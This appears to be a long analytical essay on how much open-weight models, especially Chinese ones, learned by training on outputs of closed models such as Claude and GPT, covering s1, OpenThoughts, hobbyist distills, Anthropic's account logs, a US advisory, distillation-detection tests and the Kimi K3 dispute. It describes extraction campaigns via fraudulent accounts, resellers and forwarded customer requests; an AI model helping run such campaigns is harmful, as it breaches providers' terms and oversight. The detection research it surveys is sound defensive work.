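OpenAI accused DeepSeek of extracting reasoning traces from its models, according to Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* Whether or not that was true, DeepSeek's R1 gave everyone else a teacher model they could use freely. Anyone who downloads it can generate traces on rented machines, without an account that could be banned. They can also read R1's full probabilities, which API customers usually can't. Willison (2025) quoted Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, who was surprised that about 800,000 samples were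 enough to turn other models into reasoning models. Clark expected people to use R1 to convert any model they liked.

### s1 and the thousand examples

Later that month, Muennighoff and colleagues, mostly at Stanford and the University of Washington, showed that far fewer examples could be enough. They collected 59,029 questions from 16 sources, including old contest problems and Stanford's doctoral exams in probability. They sent each question to a Gemini reasoning model through Google's API and saved the trace and answer.

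They then removed badly formatted examples and any question that either of two Qwen models could already solve, which left 24,496 examples. From these they picked 1,000 across 50 subject areas, favouring long traces as a sign of difficulty. Fine-tuning the instruction-tuned 32B Qwen model on this set took 26 minutes on 16 Nvidia H100 chips. That is about seven chip-hours, or perhaps $20 at 2025 rental prices.

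The fine-tuned model solved 15 of the 30 problems on the 2024 AIME, up from 8 before the training. It solved 17 with budget forcing, in which a program keeps the model reasoning by adding the word "Wait" when it would otherwise stop. The Gemini teacher solved 18. Thirty problems is a small test, but with budget forcing the model also improved on 500 other competition problems (from 84.0% to 93.0%) and on GPQA Diamond (from 49.0% to 59.6%).

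To get the 1,000 traces, the researchers collected about 59,000 from Gemini and used their lengths to choose the best. A model trained on a random 1,000 that had passed the quality filter solved only 11 of the 30 AIME problems. A model trained on all 59,000 solved 16, but training it took 394 chip-hours. Someone who wanted to send fewer queries could do most of the filtering before sending any questions, because only the last step needs the traces. So a closed model's developer might see anything from a few thousand queries to tens of thousands.

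An automatic grader marked only 53.6% of the thousand training solutions correct. Muennighoff and colleagues kept the rest because they wanted to teach the process of reasoning. The student model still improved, which suggests that it learned more from Gemini's reasoning than from Gemini's answers.

Google soon hid Gemini's traces from users, probably because it feared distillation, according to Interconnects. By then, this made little difference to the project. Its next version, s1.1, used traces from R1 instead, according to the survey *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026).

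### The strongest model isn't always the best teacher

s1 tested only a few choices about data. Guha, Marten and colleagues (2025), in *OpenThoughts*, ran more than 1,000 experiments to find out which choices matter. In each one, they changed a single part of the recipe, produced 31,600 examples, and fine-tuned the same 7B Qwen model on them. They then compared the resulting models on eight tests of mathematics, coding and science.

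One experiment compared reasoning models as teachers. R1 beat QwQ-32B, a smaller open-weight reasoning model from Alibaba, by 8 to 23 points on three of the tests, but students trained on QwQ's traces did better than those trained on R1's. With traces from coding questions, QwQ's student averaged 44.2% across the tests, compared with 42.3% for R1's. With traces from mathematics questions, the averages were 44.2% and 41.6%. Students trained on traces from a third model, Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning-plus, averaged only about 30%.

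Guha and colleagues don't explain the difference. One possibility is that QwQ's traces were closer to text the student was already likely to generate, since both models belong to the Qwen family. Interconnects reports that researchers have seen many cases in which a particular teacher unexpectedly made a student worse. A closed model's test scores are therefore a poor guide to how much a student will gain from training on its text.

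In the same experiments, removing answers that looked wrong didn't help, which fits with s1's success despite the many errors in its training data. Drawing questions from one or two good sources worked better than mixing 16 sources. Collecting 16 answers to each question worked about as well as collecting more questions, so someone collecting a model's outputs can build a large dataset from fairly few questions.

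Guha and colleagues then used the best choices to build a set of 1.2 million examples, with QwQ as the teacher. The 7B model they trained on it scored 53.3% on the 2025 AIME, against 38.0% for DeepSeek's 7B student. They also report a 20-point lead on GPQA Diamond, but I would discount most of it because they measured DeepSeek's student at 33.2%, while DeepSeek had reported 49.1% for the same model. Differences in how the two groups ran the test could account for much of the gap.

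The reasoning in this dataset came from an open-weight model, but Guha and colleagues used small closed models from OpenAI to write some of the questions in their experiments and to select difficult questions for the final set.

Newer models have surpassed these results. *Diagnosing On-Policy Self-Distillation for Reasoning Language Models* (2026) reports that DeepSeek's 1.5B student averaged 41.1% on three coding tests, while Alibaba's newer Qwen3-1.7B averaged 58.8%.

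### From Claude to a laptop

By 2026, hobbyists were publishing many small models trained on Claude's reasoning. Most are on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models and datasets. A typical one is TeichAI's *Qwen3.5 4B Claude Opus Reasoning Distill*, published on 24 March 2026 according to Featherless (2026), a company that hosts open models. TeichAI, which has two members, had already published 16 datasets by late 2025, including about 1,000 examples each from Google's Gemini 3 Pro and OpenAI's GPT-5.1.

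People first sent questions to Claude and saved its reasoning and answers. TeichAI used four public datasets of these exchanges, with 4,036 examples in total. Three were its own, with 887 examples from Claude Opus 4.6, 250 from Opus 4.5 and 799 from the cheaper Sonnet 4.6. The fourth came from another Hugging Face user, Crownelius, and had 2,100 examples from Opus 4.6, more than half the total. Collecting all the examples probably cost no more than a few hundred dollars.

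TeichAI then fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B, a small open-weight model from Alibaba, with a single pass through the data. It computed the loss only on the assistant's text, including the reasoning. TeichAI released the result under the Apache 2.0 licence, which, unlike Anthropic's terms, doesn't ban training competing models.

Finally, TeichAI published compressed copies as *Qwen3.5-4B-Claude-Opus-Reasoning-Distill-GGUF*. Compression stores each weight with fewer bits so the model needs less memory, and GGUF is a file format for running models on ordinary computers. TeichAI publishes such copies of many of its models. The profile page of Rafiee, a TeichAI member, shows about 1,600 downloads for the compressed copy of a 14B model trained on Claude Sonnet 4.5's outputs. The uncompressed 4B model had only 100 downloads in a month.

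Other developers copy the training method as well as the models. For *Qwen3.6-27B*, rico03 used a method published by the developer Jackrong to tune a newer Qwen model on about 14,000 Claude traces. Compressed copies of the tuned model are also on Hugging Face.

### Do the Claude copies beat their base models?

TeichAI reports that its 4B model beat the original Qwen on four benchmarks, tied on one and lost on two. These results are close to worthless. MMLU questions have four options, so random guessing gets 25%. The original scored 25.6% and the tuned model 23.2%. Qwen3.5-4B is certainly better than chance, so something was probably wrong with the test. The tie on GPQA Diamond, at 28.3%, was also close to chance.

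Independent tests of these models are rare. The most relevant one covers a larger relative, Qwopus3.5-27B-v3, which Jackrong built from Qwen3.5-27B. Benjamin Marie compared the two and found that Jackrong's version used substantially fewer tokens. According to Jackrong's summary, it also matched or beat the original on most tasks, but Marie titled his report "Trading Accuracy for Efficiency", which suggests a less favourable result. The comparison is also an imperfect test of distillation, because Jackrong had changed the data for this version and added reinforcement learning for tool use.

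The previous version was trained mainly on reasoning traces from Claude and similar models. In Jackrong's own test on 164 programming problems, it solved 152, while the original Qwen solved 155 and the newer version 157. Differences of two or three problems could easily be chance, but the results don't suggest that Claude's traces made the model better at programming.

The labels on these models aren't reliable either. Jackrong concluded that some of the "Claude" traces in public datasets may be fabricated. In *Qwen2.5 7B Manus Distill*, another developer, namanadep, withdrew a claim to have distilled six named frontier models after rechecking where the training data came from. The number of models with "Claude" in their names is therefore a poor measure of how much of Claude's ability has spread.

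### What the base model has to bring

Training on 1,000 traces helped a lot in s1, while 4,000 seem to have done little for TeichAI. Muennighoff and colleagues suggest that their Qwen model had already seen a great deal of reasoning during pretraining, and that fine-tuning "just activates" an ability it already had. The Berkeley group gave a similar explanation for why imitation failed in 2023.

The strongest evidence for this comes from training different base models on the same data. DeepSeek trained its four Qwen students on the same samples, and their AIME scores ranged from 28.9% for the smallest to 72.6% for the largest. Bespoke Labs, a start-up, trained models of two sizes on about 17,000 of R1's traces. The 32B model scored 63.3% on the 2024 AIME and the 7B model 14.3%. Different teams reported those two scores, but a 49-point gap is too large for differences in test procedures to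 explain. Small models can catch up with enough data. The OpenThoughts project's 7B models went from 29.3% with 114,000 examples to 69.0% with 1.2 million, though the recipe had also improved.

Base models can also learn to reason without a teacher. DeepSeek applied reinforcement learning to a 7B mathematics model that Alibaba had released in August 2024. OpenAI announced o1 a month later, so the model's original training data couldn't have included traces from reasoning models like o1. After this training, the model scored 22.3% on the 2024 AIME, compared with 7.9% for Alibaba's instruction-tuned version.

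Fine-tuning still depends heavily on what the base model already knows, as the 2023 studies found. But if the base model is strong and the traces are good, a small dataset can produce a large improvement on difficult problems.

Training on reasoning traces should improve a model less if it has already learned to reason, which may be why the Claude copies disappoint. s1 started from a 2024 Qwen model that didn't write long traces, whereas Qwen3.5 already does. A few thousand more traces may mainly change its style and shorten its reasoning.

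A strong model may still improve a lot in areas where it lacks practice, such as agent work, where a model carries out a task by running commands and reading the results. In *QLORA SFT Distillation Effects on Qwen3.6 27B Agentic Coding Harness Fluency*, a developer fine-tuned Qwen3.6-27B on about 1,000 records of a frontier model successfully completing coding tasks. The records included the frontier model's actions but not its private reasoning, and Qwen3.6-27B improved by roughly 10 points. When the developer added about 500 records from a Qwen model with its reasoning included, the new version did much worse and often got stuck in loops.

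## What shows that leading open models learned from closed ones?

Hobbyists usually name the closed model they copied, though not always correctly. Large companies rarely do, so outsiders need other evidence to tell whether DeepSeek, Moonshot or Alibaba trained its open-weight models on text from Claude or GPT. That evidence comes from closed-model developers' access logs, US government statements, Chinese developers' own papers and patents, and tests that infer from a model's behaviour which model it learned from. It makes it very likely that several leading Chinese companies collected closed models' outputs on a large scale and trained on some of them. The evidence is much weaker on which outputs were used to train which released model.

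### What Anthropic's logs recorded

Anthropic has made the most detailed accusations. In February 2026, it reported that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had generated over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, and the companies reached the model through resellers.

Anthropic identified the companies from IP addresses, request metadata, and in some cases tips from other firms that had seen the same activity. It traced some accounts to specific researchers at DeepSeek and matched others to the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. It also cited the repetition of prompts. An ordinary customer might ask for a careful data analysis once, but variations on one such prompt can arrive tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts.

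In a 10 June letter to two US senators, Anthropic blamed operators affiliated with Alibaba for more than 28.8 million exchanges with Claude between 22 April and 5 June, according to *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities* (2026), a Reuters story carried by AsiaOne. In September, Anthropic accused seven Chinese companies in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) and gave counts for five. The table shows the minimum number of exchanges given in each report.

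| Company | February report | September report | Period of the September count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | – | 151 million | May to July |
| Moonshot | 3.4 million | 23 million | May to July |
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 12.1 million | 14 days in July |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | – | 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July |
| Xiaomi | – | 400,000 | 20 days in March and April |
| MiniMax | 13 million | no count | – |
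| SenseTime | – | no count | – |

The September counts cover periods of very different lengths, so they can't be used to rank the companies. DeepSeek's daily rate, for example, was more than three times Moonshot's. The June and September figures for Alibaba overlap, so adding them would count some exchanges twice.

The number of exchanges is also a poor guide to the amount of training data. Anthropic found that Moonshot and DeepSeek had secretly forwarded some of their own customers' requests to Claude and returned Claude's answers as if their own models had written them. In one ten-day period, Moonshot forwarded almost 300,000 requests this way. It saved at least some of the answers for training, but it also used them to serve customers. Over one ten-day period, Zhipu used most of its exchanges to clean up text it had already collected.

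DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges were less than 1% of the February total, but even a small number can matter. The s1 project got a large improvement from only 1,000 well-chosen examples.

### From a log to a trained model

Access logs are good evidence that someone collected a model's answers. They usually can't show whether the answers were used for training, because training takes place on the other company's computers. A few cases in Anthropic's reports come closer to showing this.

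MiniMax is one example. Anthropic detected its campaign to collect Claude's outputs before MiniMax released the model it was training, and then compared the traffic with the company's public product plans. When Anthropic released a new Claude model during the campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours, as one would expect of a company that wanted the best available training data.

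In other cases, the companies used Claude to do the training work. According to Anthropic, SenseTime had Claude write the software for its distillation project, then launch and monitor the training runs. Zhipu used Claude to clean up Claude's own reasoning traces for its GLM models. People who ask Claude to help build a training pipeline also send Anthropic a description of it, which is much stronger evidence of distillation than a large number of questions.

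Anthropic's claim that Alibaba used reasoning collected from Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 to train Qwen 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 is harder to assess. The exchanges Anthropic has counted publicly began on 22 April 2026, but Qwen 3.5 was out by March, when TeichAI published a fine-tuned version of it, so the published counts don't support the claim about the original Qwen 3.5. Alibaba may have started collecting earlier or used the data in a later update.

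Anthropic has published only samples of what it found, so outsiders can't check who was behind the accounts. It also has reasons to emphasise the problem, since it competes with these companies and supports limits on chip exports to China. Its claims have some support from other developers. Just Security reports that OpenAI told a congressional committee in February that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions, and that Google described similar attempts against Gemini. All three companies would benefit from tighter rules, but it would be surprising if they had all invented the same pattern.

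### The joint advisory

On 8 September 2026, the US government published its most detailed accusation, a joint advisory on Chinese companies' distillation of American models from the FBI, the NSA (the main US electronic intelligence agency) and CISA (the civilian cybersecurity agency). The advisory accuses DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of extracting billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge.

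The agencies call distillation the "critical core" of these companies' model development, and cite the scale and sophistication of the campaigns as evidence. But these don't establish how much the models improved, because a company can collect a great deal of text and gain little from it. To show that distillation was the core, the agencies would need evidence of how the models would have performed without it.

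The advisory names the teacher and student models, so readers can check its dates. It lists twelve US models that it says DeepSeek used between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025, and at least eight of the twelve models came out after both releases, including Claude 3.7 (February 2025), GPT-5 (August 2025) and Claude Sonnet 4.5 (late September 2025).

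Later versions of DeepSeek's models explain part of this. DeepSeek updated R1 in May 2025, and released V3.1 in August and V3.2 in December. It could have used text from Claude 3.7 in the R1 update and text from Claude Sonnet 4.5 in V3.2. But neither GPT-5 nor Claude Sonnet 4.5 existed in mid-2025, when the agencies say this period of distillation ended, so either the dates or the list must be wrong.

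The list also provides little information about the original R1, the model that made DeepSeek famous. Of the listed models, only GPT-4 and GPT-4o were certainly available in time for R1. OpenAI's o1, the reasoning model that R1 matched on several tests, isn't on the list, even though OpenAI had accused DeepSeek of extracting its models' reasoning.

Moonshot's list of distilled "frontier" models also has odd entries, such as GPT-3, which dates from 2020, and gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model from OpenAI.

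The main accusation may still be true despite these mistakes. The agencies may have intelligence they can't publish, and the advisory broadly agrees with what the companies reported. But some of the advisory's evidence may come from those same companies, so the agreement may not be independent confirmation. The advisory deserves some weight on whether the campaigns happened, but very little on which closed model contributed to which open one.

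### What Chinese developers have published

Researchers who describe training on a rival's outputs have little reason to make it up, so their own papers are the most direct evidence. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese academic papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents. Its findings appear in AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), which describes three papers:

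- In November 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1. They translated them with another OpenAI model to make 10,750 examples in two languages, and used these to train Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B further.
- In April 2025, Alibaba's own researchers described using GPT-4 and GPT-4o to write training material in languages other than Chinese. They refined and scored it before training smaller Qwen models.
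- In February 2026, researchers from the same university and the food-delivery company Meituan used GPT-4o to write plans for teams of AI agents working on programming problems. They trained a smaller model to produce such plans.

The Alibaba paper is the most important of the three because it shows a leading open-weight developer training its own models on OpenAI's text. But it covers a specific research project, and none of the three papers establishes what Alibaba used to train its flagship models. Published papers are strong evidence about the models they describe. However, a company that had broken a supplier's terms to train a flagship model would probably leave that out of its papers, so a paper that doesn't mention closed models' outputs is only weak evidence that nobody used any.

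The government documents are also relevant to the advisory's claim about Beijing. They encourage distillation as a way to make AI cheaper for manufacturers, but contain no instruction for companies to distil American models.

### Inferring the teacher from the student

Anyone can download an open-weight model and test it, so in principle people can look for a closed model's influence without relying on a company or a government.

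The most relevant test comes from Rawat, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs*. It uses the fact that training on a teacher's text makes that text more predictable to the student. One could simply measure how well a model predicts text from each possible teacher, but some text is easy for every model to predict. The researchers therefore compare the student with an earlier version of itself:

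`score = ℓ_R(y) − ℓ_S(y)`

Here `y` is an answer from a possible teacher, `S` is the student, and `R` is the reference, which is the earlier version of the student. `ℓ` is the average loss per token, which is lower when a model predicts the text better. Suppose the loss on R1's answers fell from 1.2 in the reference to 0.9 in the student, while the loss on Claude's answers fell from 1.1 to 1.0. The scores would be 0.3 and 0.1, so R1 would be the more likely teacher.

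Rawat and colleagues first tried this on 19 small models they trained themselves, and picked the right teacher from four candidates every time. In one experiment, 32 training examples were enough to identify the teacher. They then tested DeepSeek's six distilled models and s1.1, all trained on R1's outputs. R1 ranked first among ten candidate teachers for all seven.

It is harder to tell whether any of the candidates was the teacher, because the test then needs a threshold for how large a lead counts as evidence. When the researchers set the threshold using other students of R1, they detected R1's influence in six of the seven models, and they never misidentified another model as the teacher when they left R1 off the list. When they set it without any students of the teacher in question, the test was right only 60.5% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, and in 5 of 19 cases it identified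 a model that was not the teacher.

An even bigger problem is that the test depends on reasoning traces. When Rawat and colleagues used only R1's final answers, they never correctly identified R1 as the teacher. OpenAI and Anthropic hide their models' full traces, so outsiders can't run the strongest version of the test on the disputed cases. The two companies could, since they have the traces and can download the suspected students.

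The researchers nevertheless tried their method on R1, using an older and much smaller DeepSeek model as the reference. OpenAI's o1 and Alibaba's QwQ-32B-Preview ranked near the top. A second test used the fact that o1 writes an unusual number of characters outside the basic English set. A model trained on o1's text should predict that text better with those characters than with plain-text codes in their place. The difference in loss between the two versions was 0.06 to 0.07 for four models the researchers had trained on o1's outputs, and 0.94 for R1.

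This suggests that R1 may have learned from o1 but is far from proving it. R1's difference is so much larger than the known students' that something besides distillation probably contributed, such as the many other changes between R1 and the old reference model. One of Google's Gemma models also showed a difference of 0.04, though the researchers didn't expect it to have learned from o1. Models can pick up another model's habits from text on the web, and a test like this can't easily distinguish that from deliberate copying. Rawat and colleagues call these results preliminary.

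A closed model's developer could make the test easier by adding a watermark, a hidden statistical pattern in the model's word choices that students might inherit. *Watermark Basins* (2026) tested this on 1,200 small students with 24 designs. At a threshold that should wrongly flag at most one in 1,000 models that aren't students, a new method detected 45% of the students, compared with 1.3% for an older method. At a looser threshold that allows one false alarm in 20, the new method detected 96 to 100% of the students of four teachers. But the largest student had only 8.2 billion parameters, and the method can't detect training on text that a model wrote before its developer added the watermark.

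*Knowledge Distillation Detection for Open-weights Models* (Shi, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) describes another method, which needs only the student's weights and access to the teacher's API. That would suit the disputes over Claude and GPT well, but the researchers tested it on models that classify or generate images, so it isn't yet clear whether it works for language models.

### Kimi K3 and Claude Fable 5

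The most public dispute concerns Kimi K3, an open-weight model with 2.8 trillion parameters that Moonshot released in July 2026. According to Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026), developers in a blind test preferred it to every leading US model for building the visible parts of websites and apps. Those models included Claude Fable 5, Anthropic's best generally available model at the time.

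On 22 July, Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology adviser, accused Moonshot of covertly distilling Fable 5 on a large scale. He presented no evidence that Fable 5's outputs had gone into K3 (Chow, 2026, *Trump tech official accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*). AI researchers disagreed about whether Moonshot would have had time to use those outputs.

Moonshot employee Randy Xian replied on X that Fable 5 had gone public on 1 July and K3 had launched on 15 July, and joked that training a new frontier model in 15 days deserved a world record. *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) also quotes experts who called the accusation "political" and "reckless" and pointed out that nobody holds a copyright in a model's output. The copyright point is relevant to whether distillation is theft, but not to whether it happened.

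Xian's dates leave out Fable 5's first release. The model became available to the public on 9 June, as AWS (2026), which sells access to it, and Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public*, reported that day. Anthropic disabled it after the US government restricted it on 12 June, and it became available again on 1 July. K3 launched on 16 July US time, early on 17 July in Beijing. Moonshot therefore had 37 days between Fable 5's first release and K3's launch, and Fable 5 was available for roughly 18 of them.

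That is far too short to pretrain a model of K3's size, so most of K3's knowledge can't have come from Fable 5. But Moonshot could have added Fable 5's text in a final round of fine-tuning, which takes much less time. By Anthropic's count, Moonshot averaged about 250,000 exchanges a day with Claude from May to July. At that rate, even the three days in June would have produced about as many examples as the 800,000 DeepSeek used to train its R1 students. The schedule would have been tight, since Moonshot also had to test the model before release, but Xian's argument doesn't rule out this kind of fine-tuning.

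In Moonshot's formal denial, Huang Zhenxin, who runs its business with corporate customers, told reporters that K3 was not a distilled copy of an existing model and that its improvement came mainly from original changes to its architecture. 李 (2026), in *Kimi K3火了，月之暗面回应争议*, reports his remarks and Moonshot's estimate that the changes made K3 about 2.5 times as efficient to scale up as its predecessor, K2. These claims could all be true even if Moonshot also trained K3 on some of Claude's answers.

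Several outside observers doubted that distillation alone could explain K3, including Dean Ball of OpenAI, who was otherwise very critical of the release. Anastasios Angelopoulos, who runs Arena, the company behind the blind test, told The Information that K3 challenged the idea that Chinese open models advance simply by learning from American ones. The essay *On Kimi K3 Its Capabilities and Related Discontents* argues that distillation from Claude, and probably from Fable 5, was part of the explanation but nowhere near all of it.

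The joint advisory repeated the accusation in September, stating that Moonshot had extracted "significant" Fable 5 data to train K3. Anthropic's report from the same month doesn't support this. It states that only one of its cases involved Fable or the related Mythos models, and the only attempt on Fable it describes was by Zhipu, which gave up after running into Fable's safeguards. Anthropic found that the great majority of the customer requests Moonshot forwarded to Claude went to Opus, an older and less capable line of models.

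Moonshot could have bought Fable 5's answers from a reseller without Anthropic noticing, or the agencies may know something that Anthropic doesn't. On the public evidence, though, Moonshot probably trained some of its models on Claude's outputs, and it is plausible but unproven that K3 learned from Fable 5 in particular. Anthropic could make the case much clearer by testing K3's published weights against its private records of Fable 5's reasoning, but it would need a suitable earlier Kimi model for comparison.

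### China's reply

China's commerce ministry responded to the advisory on 9 September. It called the accusations groundless and described distillation as a neutral technique that developers everywhere use, including American ones. It also threatened countermeasures if the United States used distillation as a reason to suppress Chinese companies. Chen and Li (2026) reported the statement in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, and added that the agencies had provided no evidence.

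The complaint about evidence is partly fair, because the advisory lists models without giving readers a way to check the lists. But the ministry's statement, as reported, defends distillation in general and doesn't address the fake accounts or the forwarded customer requests. Chinese officials had been a little more accommodating in private. At a meeting in Chengdu in July, according to AsiaOne, they defended distillation as a standard technique and made no firm commitments, but said they were open to acting where it amounted to theft of intellectual property.

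In July, the ministry had also claimed that many US companies use Chinese models for distillation. Chen and Li give no examples, but the general claim is easy to believe.

### Western models trained on other companies' text

Researchers at American universities and Microsoft trained Alpaca, Vicuna and Orca on text from OpenAI's models in 2023. Rawat and colleagues cite Microsoft's Phi models as strong models built with distillation. Microsoft is a close partner of OpenAI and presumably had its permission, but Stanford's Alpaca team noted that OpenAI's terms ban using its outputs to develop competing models.

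Western developers have also used Chinese models as teachers. The second version of s1 and Bespoke Labs' models were trained on reasoning traces from R1, and the OpenThoughts models on traces from QwQ. Anyone can run R1 and QwQ on their own machines, so the developers didn't need fake accounts and could describe their methods openly.

Rawat and colleagues also tested gpt-oss, OpenAI's own open-weight models, and found that R1 and QwQ were the most likely teachers. This is weak evidence because the researchers had no suitable earlier version to compare with and used GPT-2 XL, a model from 2019. R1 and QwQ may also resemble gpt-oss because all of them learned from o1, in which case the test would have mistaken models that share a teacher with gpt-oss for its teachers.

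None of these examples involves an American company secretly collecting a rival's outputs on the scale that Anthropic describes. But the public evidence would look much the same if large American companies were quietly training on Chinese models' text. Anthropic found the Chinese campaigns because the requests went through its systems. DeepSeek has no record of what people do with R1 after they download it, so an American company could generate millions of R1's answers on its own machines without DeepSeek knowing.

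## How much do leading open models owe to closed ones?

Several leading Chinese companies very probably trained open-weight models on text from Claude and GPT, but those models might not be much weaker without it. Suppose Moonshot used a few million of Claude's answers to train a Kimi model. How much the model owes Claude depends on how much longer Moonshot would have needed to release nearly the same model without those answers. It owes very little if the delay would have been two weeks, and a lot if it would have been a year. Access logs don't show how long that delay would have been, because they record only what a company collected.

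### Counting the tokens

In February 2026, Anthropic counted 16 million exchanges between Claude and three Chinese companies. It didn't say how long they were, so any estimate of the amount of text needs an assumption. At 2,000 to 10,000 tokens each, the total is:

`16 million × 2,000 = 32 billion tokens`

`16 million × 10,000 = 160 billion tokens`

Lambert's newsletter, Interconnects, assumes 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange and estimates a total of 150 to 400 billion tokens. For comparison, *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a report from the Washington think tank CNAS, cites an estimate of 6.4 billion tokens for the fine-tuning data behind DeepSeek's R1. That is about 8,000 tokens for each of roughly 800,000 samples. Those samples included full reasoning traces, which Anthropic hides, so even 10,000 tokens per exchange may be too high for Claude.

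Moonshot reported pretraining its Kimi K2 model on 15.5 trillion tokens. The text from the 16 million harvested exchanges would be only about 0.2% to 1% of that. But 16 million is 20 times the number of samples DeepSeek used to train the six published models it distilled from R1, and those models improved greatly.

Neither ratio measures how much a model improved. The percentage compares the amount of fine-tuning data with the amount of pretraining data, but a little fine-tuning can change a model a great deal, as s1's 1,000 traces did. The factor of 20 doesn't account for how quickly extra examples can stop helping, as they did for s1 after its best 1,000 traces. Also, the models fine-tuned on R1's outputs hadn't learned to write long reasoning beforehand, whereas a new Qwen or Kimi model already has.

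Anthropic's later counts are much higher. The five from September total about 190 million exchanges, or 380 billion to 1.9 trillion tokens on the same assumptions. That would be 2.5% to 12% of a pretraining set like Kimi K2's, though five different companies collected the exchanges and used some of them for other purposes, such as answering their own customers. If Anthropic counts every request as an exchange, the total includes a lot of repetition, because a coding agent typically resends its earlier steps with each new request.

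Averages across companies can mislead too, because the three companies' shares of the February haul were far from equal. CNAS argues that the haul, even divided among the three, exceeded R1's fine-tuning data "by orders of magnitude". By Lambert's estimate, an equal share would be 8 to 21 times the size of that data, or about one order of magnitude. But DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges, even at 25,000 tokens each, come to less than 4 billion tokens, which is smaller than R1's fine-tuning set. Interconnects expected them to have a negligible effect on DeepSeek's next model.

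### What a token count leaves out

A closed model can also help while producing very little text for a student to copy, for example by grading the student's attempts during reinforcement learning. A simple program can check the answer to a sum, but only a very capable model could judge some harder tasks. CNAS gives the example of converting a whole codebase to another programming language without losing any features. The grader may return only a single number, but that number determines which of the student's attempts the training makes more likely.

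According to Anthropic, DeepSeek had Claude grade answers against written criteria. Lambert doubts that this had much effect. He points out that DeepSeek collected very few samples, that model graders are unreliable during reinforcement learning, and that companies couldn't afford to use a model as expensive as Claude Fable 5 this way. He thinks DeepSeek was probably running a small experiment or collecting examples to begin training its own grading model. Such examples could still be useful, since a company would need to pay for only a few thousand grades from Claude and could then run its own grader as often as it liked.

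A closed model can also write the problems a student model trains on. For a coding agent, a problem might be a small software project with a bug in it and tests that pass only once the bug is fixed. Claude could write such a project in a few thousand tokens, and the student could attempt it thousands of times. The student would train entirely on its own attempts, so a search of its training data for Claude's answers would find nothing.

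Some of the help doesn't involve training data. The joint advisory says MiniMax used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to write and improve its internal software. This presumably sped up MiniMax's engineers, as it does Anthropic's ordinary customers.

An open model can also owe something to a closed one indirectly. Thinking Machines, an American start-up, pretrained its Inkling model independently but started its fine-tuning with data from Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, according to Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox*. If Moonshot had trained K2.5 on answers from Anthropic's Claude, Inkling would owe something to Claude even though Thinking Machines took nothing directly from Anthropic.

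### The argument that they owe a lot

US agencies and Anthropic think distillation makes a large difference. The agencies' advisory says it significantly shortens development times and lowers costs for Chinese companies. It calls DeepSeek's widely quoted training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the cost of harvested data. The complaint is fair, but the agencies estimate neither the missing cost nor the time saved. Anthropic's February report likewise says that distillation lets competitors acquire abilities in a fraction of the time and cost, but it doesn't measure either for a particular model.

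CNAS makes a better argument, based on the companies' behaviour. They are technically skilled, face intense competition, and went to great trouble to reach Claude. CNAS writes that this would be "a remarkable strategic error" if the data weren't helping. This is convincing evidence that distillation helps, but not that it helps a lot. API answers cost very little compared with training a leading model, so even a modest improvement would justify the effort.

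CNAS also notes that China has a fairly undeveloped industry for selling expert-written examples and practice environments, which American laboratories buy in large quantities. Chinese developers may therefore depend on closed models for data they can't get at home. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026), an essay by a researcher at the AI company Zyphra, offers another explanation. The researcher suspects that Chinese laboratories, like Zyphra, prefer distillation because hiring people is slow, expensive and annoying, and thinks a Chinese data industry could grow quickly if companies needed one. If so, losing access to Claude would make them spend more money and delay them somewhat, but they would lose few abilities in the long run.

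Anthropic has attributed far more distillation to Alibaba than to any other company. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* had argued that large technology companies need closed models less because they have plenty of data from their own users, but at that time Anthropic had accused only independent laboratories. Alibaba evidently wanted Claude's text despite having its own data, though it may not have needed it.

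### The argument that they owe less

Many researchers who build open models think training on closed models' outputs has a real but limited benefit. Their main reason is that reinforcement learning now produces much of the improvement in leading models, and it works best on a model's own attempts. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* says that developers mostly use distilled text as a "cold start", examples that get a model good enough for reinforcement learning to take over. Interconnects adds that generating a model's attempts takes most of the computing power in reinforcement learning, and that another model's answers can't replace those attempts. On this view, access to chips limits Chinese developers more than access to Claude does.

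DeepSeek's experiments partly support this. Its large base model came close to the finished R1 through reinforcement learning alone, so a strong base model can learn to reason very well without a teacher's traces. However, its pretraining data may already have included text from closed models. The much smaller Qwen model gained far more from a teacher's traces than from reinforcement learning, so weaker base models seem to benefit more from a teacher.

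The argument about chips is also less clear-cut than it sounds, because a company can partly substitute closed models' answers for chips. Instead of generating training data with its own model on its own machines, it could pay for Claude's answers and use those machines for other work. Interconnects itself describes distillation as a shortcut to more computing power. Tighter limits on chips would therefore make access to closed models more valuable.

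The benefit also varies by skill, so an open model could owe Claude a lot for its coding and almost nothing for its mathematics. Interconnects acknowledges that distillation can bring massive gains where a developer hasn't yet built its own training process. In February, it said Claude Opus 4.6 was unusually good at agent work and therefore valuable to distill, but expected other models to catch up within months.

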